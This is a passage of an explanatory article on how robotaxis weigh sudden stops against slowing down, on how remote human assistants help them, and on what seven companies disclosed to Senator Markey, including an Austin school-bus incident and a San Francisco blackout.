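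These dangers raise the threshold for stopping. If a sudden stop leads to a rear-end crash once in 1,000 times, and such a crash is 1,000 times worse than a stop without one, the expected harm from stopping doubles and the threshold rises to about 1 in 5,000. On a freeway, where a sudden stop might cause a crash one time in ten, the threshold would be about 1 in 100. Uber's engineers tried to avoid false alarms by delaying the braking, which left the car less time when the hazard was real.

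### Slowing early and leaving more room

The conflict is sharp because the rule allows only two actions, stopping and carrying on. A car can also slow down a little and move over, which does much less harm than stopping. The next table assumes that slowing and moving over does one-twentieth as much harm as a needless stop and removes 90% of the risk. It gives the expected harm of each action, with a needless stop counted as 1.

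| Chance of hitting a person if the car carries on | Carry on | Slow down and move over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10.05 | 1 |

With the third option, stopping is best only when the probability is above about 1 in 1,050, and slowing down is best between that and about 1 in 180,000. The car would still slow down often on a busy street, as careful human drivers do.

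The assumption that slowing removes most of the risk is plausible for objects at the kerb. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 19.5 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 10 metres from 20 mph. If a costumed child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed. Driving 50 metres at 20 mph instead of 30 mph takes less than two seconds longer.

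Slowing down also gives the sensors more time. In the extra seconds, the tree may move relative to the buildings behind it, or the legs under it may come into view, and the car can raise or lower its risk estimate. Moving over helps even if the car never identifies the object, because the branches need the same clearance either way.

Both measures have limits. Oncoming traffic may leave no room to move over, and on a freeway a car travelling much more slowly than the rest is a hazard. Neither measure helps if the car hasn't detected anything. The planner also needs more than geometry to decide which stationary objects deserve caution.

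### Asking a person

A car that has slowed or stopped can ask a remote assistant for help. The assistant looks at camera images and other sensor data, then answers a question or suggests a route, while the car's software does the driving. Motional's *Smart Choices* says the company's robotaxis can connect to a trained agent whenever they are uncertain how to proceed safely and legally. An assistant would quickly recognize the tree carrier as a person with a tree.

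Koopman thinks that the industry actually relies on remote assistance to handle edge cases, and that robotaxis are not viable for general use without it, except under highly constrained conditions. He lists four requirements for remote assistance to be safe.

The car has to detect when it needs human help. This is the hardest condition to meet for unfamiliar objects, because learned models tend to be overconfident about cases they have not trained on. If the software confidently labels the tree carrier as a bush, that label won't trigger a request for help.

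The assistant also has to understand the situation, which can require reviewing what happened before the call. Koopman's examples include a person lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been struck by the car, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.

The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 134 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant can't help when a child is about to step into the road. The car has to make itself safe first, and then the assistant can help it get moving again.

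The fourth condition is that the assistant rarely makes mistakes, because the car often can't catch them. If a car asks whether a traffic light is red and gets the wrong answer, it has no better information to justify overruling the person. Companies therefore need to train assistants, set qualifications for them and monitor their work.

Anomaly detection could help with the first condition by triggering the call, but the assistants would then have to handle its false alarms. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all those cars were driving and each sent 20 false flags an hour, every assistant would get a call about every four seconds. If the cars sent flags only for objects near their path, each assistant would get a call about every three and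 a half minutes, which is manageable.

### What the companies have disclosed

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars need human help. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March. Tesla wrote that the figures would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

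Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need* reported that Waymo said improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help but gave no numbers. A typical interaction lasts a few seconds, and the car usually solves the problem before the assistant answers, according to etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*. This suggests that Waymo's cars request help fairly readily, as Koopman's first condition calls for. It doesn't show how often they fail to request help when they should.

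Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told WIRED that companies keep the numbers quiet because they would show how limited the systems are. The companies may also be protecting trade secrets. The number would also be hard to interpret by itself, because a car that rarely asks for help may be either capable or overconfident.

Some of the companies' replies to Markey bear on Koopman's other conditions, including time and control. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Both delays are short compared with the seconds an assistant needs to understand a scene. Tesla said its operators can drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort. Waymo also allows remote driving at low speeds but has never used it outside training, according to etn.se. Several companies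 said their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if the connection is too slow. This is a sensible fallback if the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

Every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on such assurances. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) recounts that a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and asked an assistant whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB found that the car relied on incorrect information from the assistant and passed the bus while its stop sign was out. Three human drivers had also passed the bus.

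One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits Koopman's argument that a car can reject bad advice only if it already has good evidence against it, and it usually asks for help because it lacks that evidence. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence, although Waymo says it trains them in US road law. Markey's office asked whether the assistant in the Austin case held a US licence.

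The newsletter Changing Lanes defends Waymo's system as closer to air traffic control than to remote driving, because the assistants give guidance and don't steer. The comparison describes the division of work fairly well, but air traffic controllers' mistakes can also cause crashes.

Koopman argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that remote assistants do part of the driving whenever they decide whether a light is red or whether the car may pass a school bus.

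Koopman also warns about many cars asking for help at once. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused a surge of requests that overwhelmed Waymo's assistants, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. If 500 cars call 70 assistants at the same moment and each call takes 30 seconds, the last cars wait about three and a half minutes for an answer. During the blackout, groups of Waymo cars sat motionless at intersections, in the way of other traffic.
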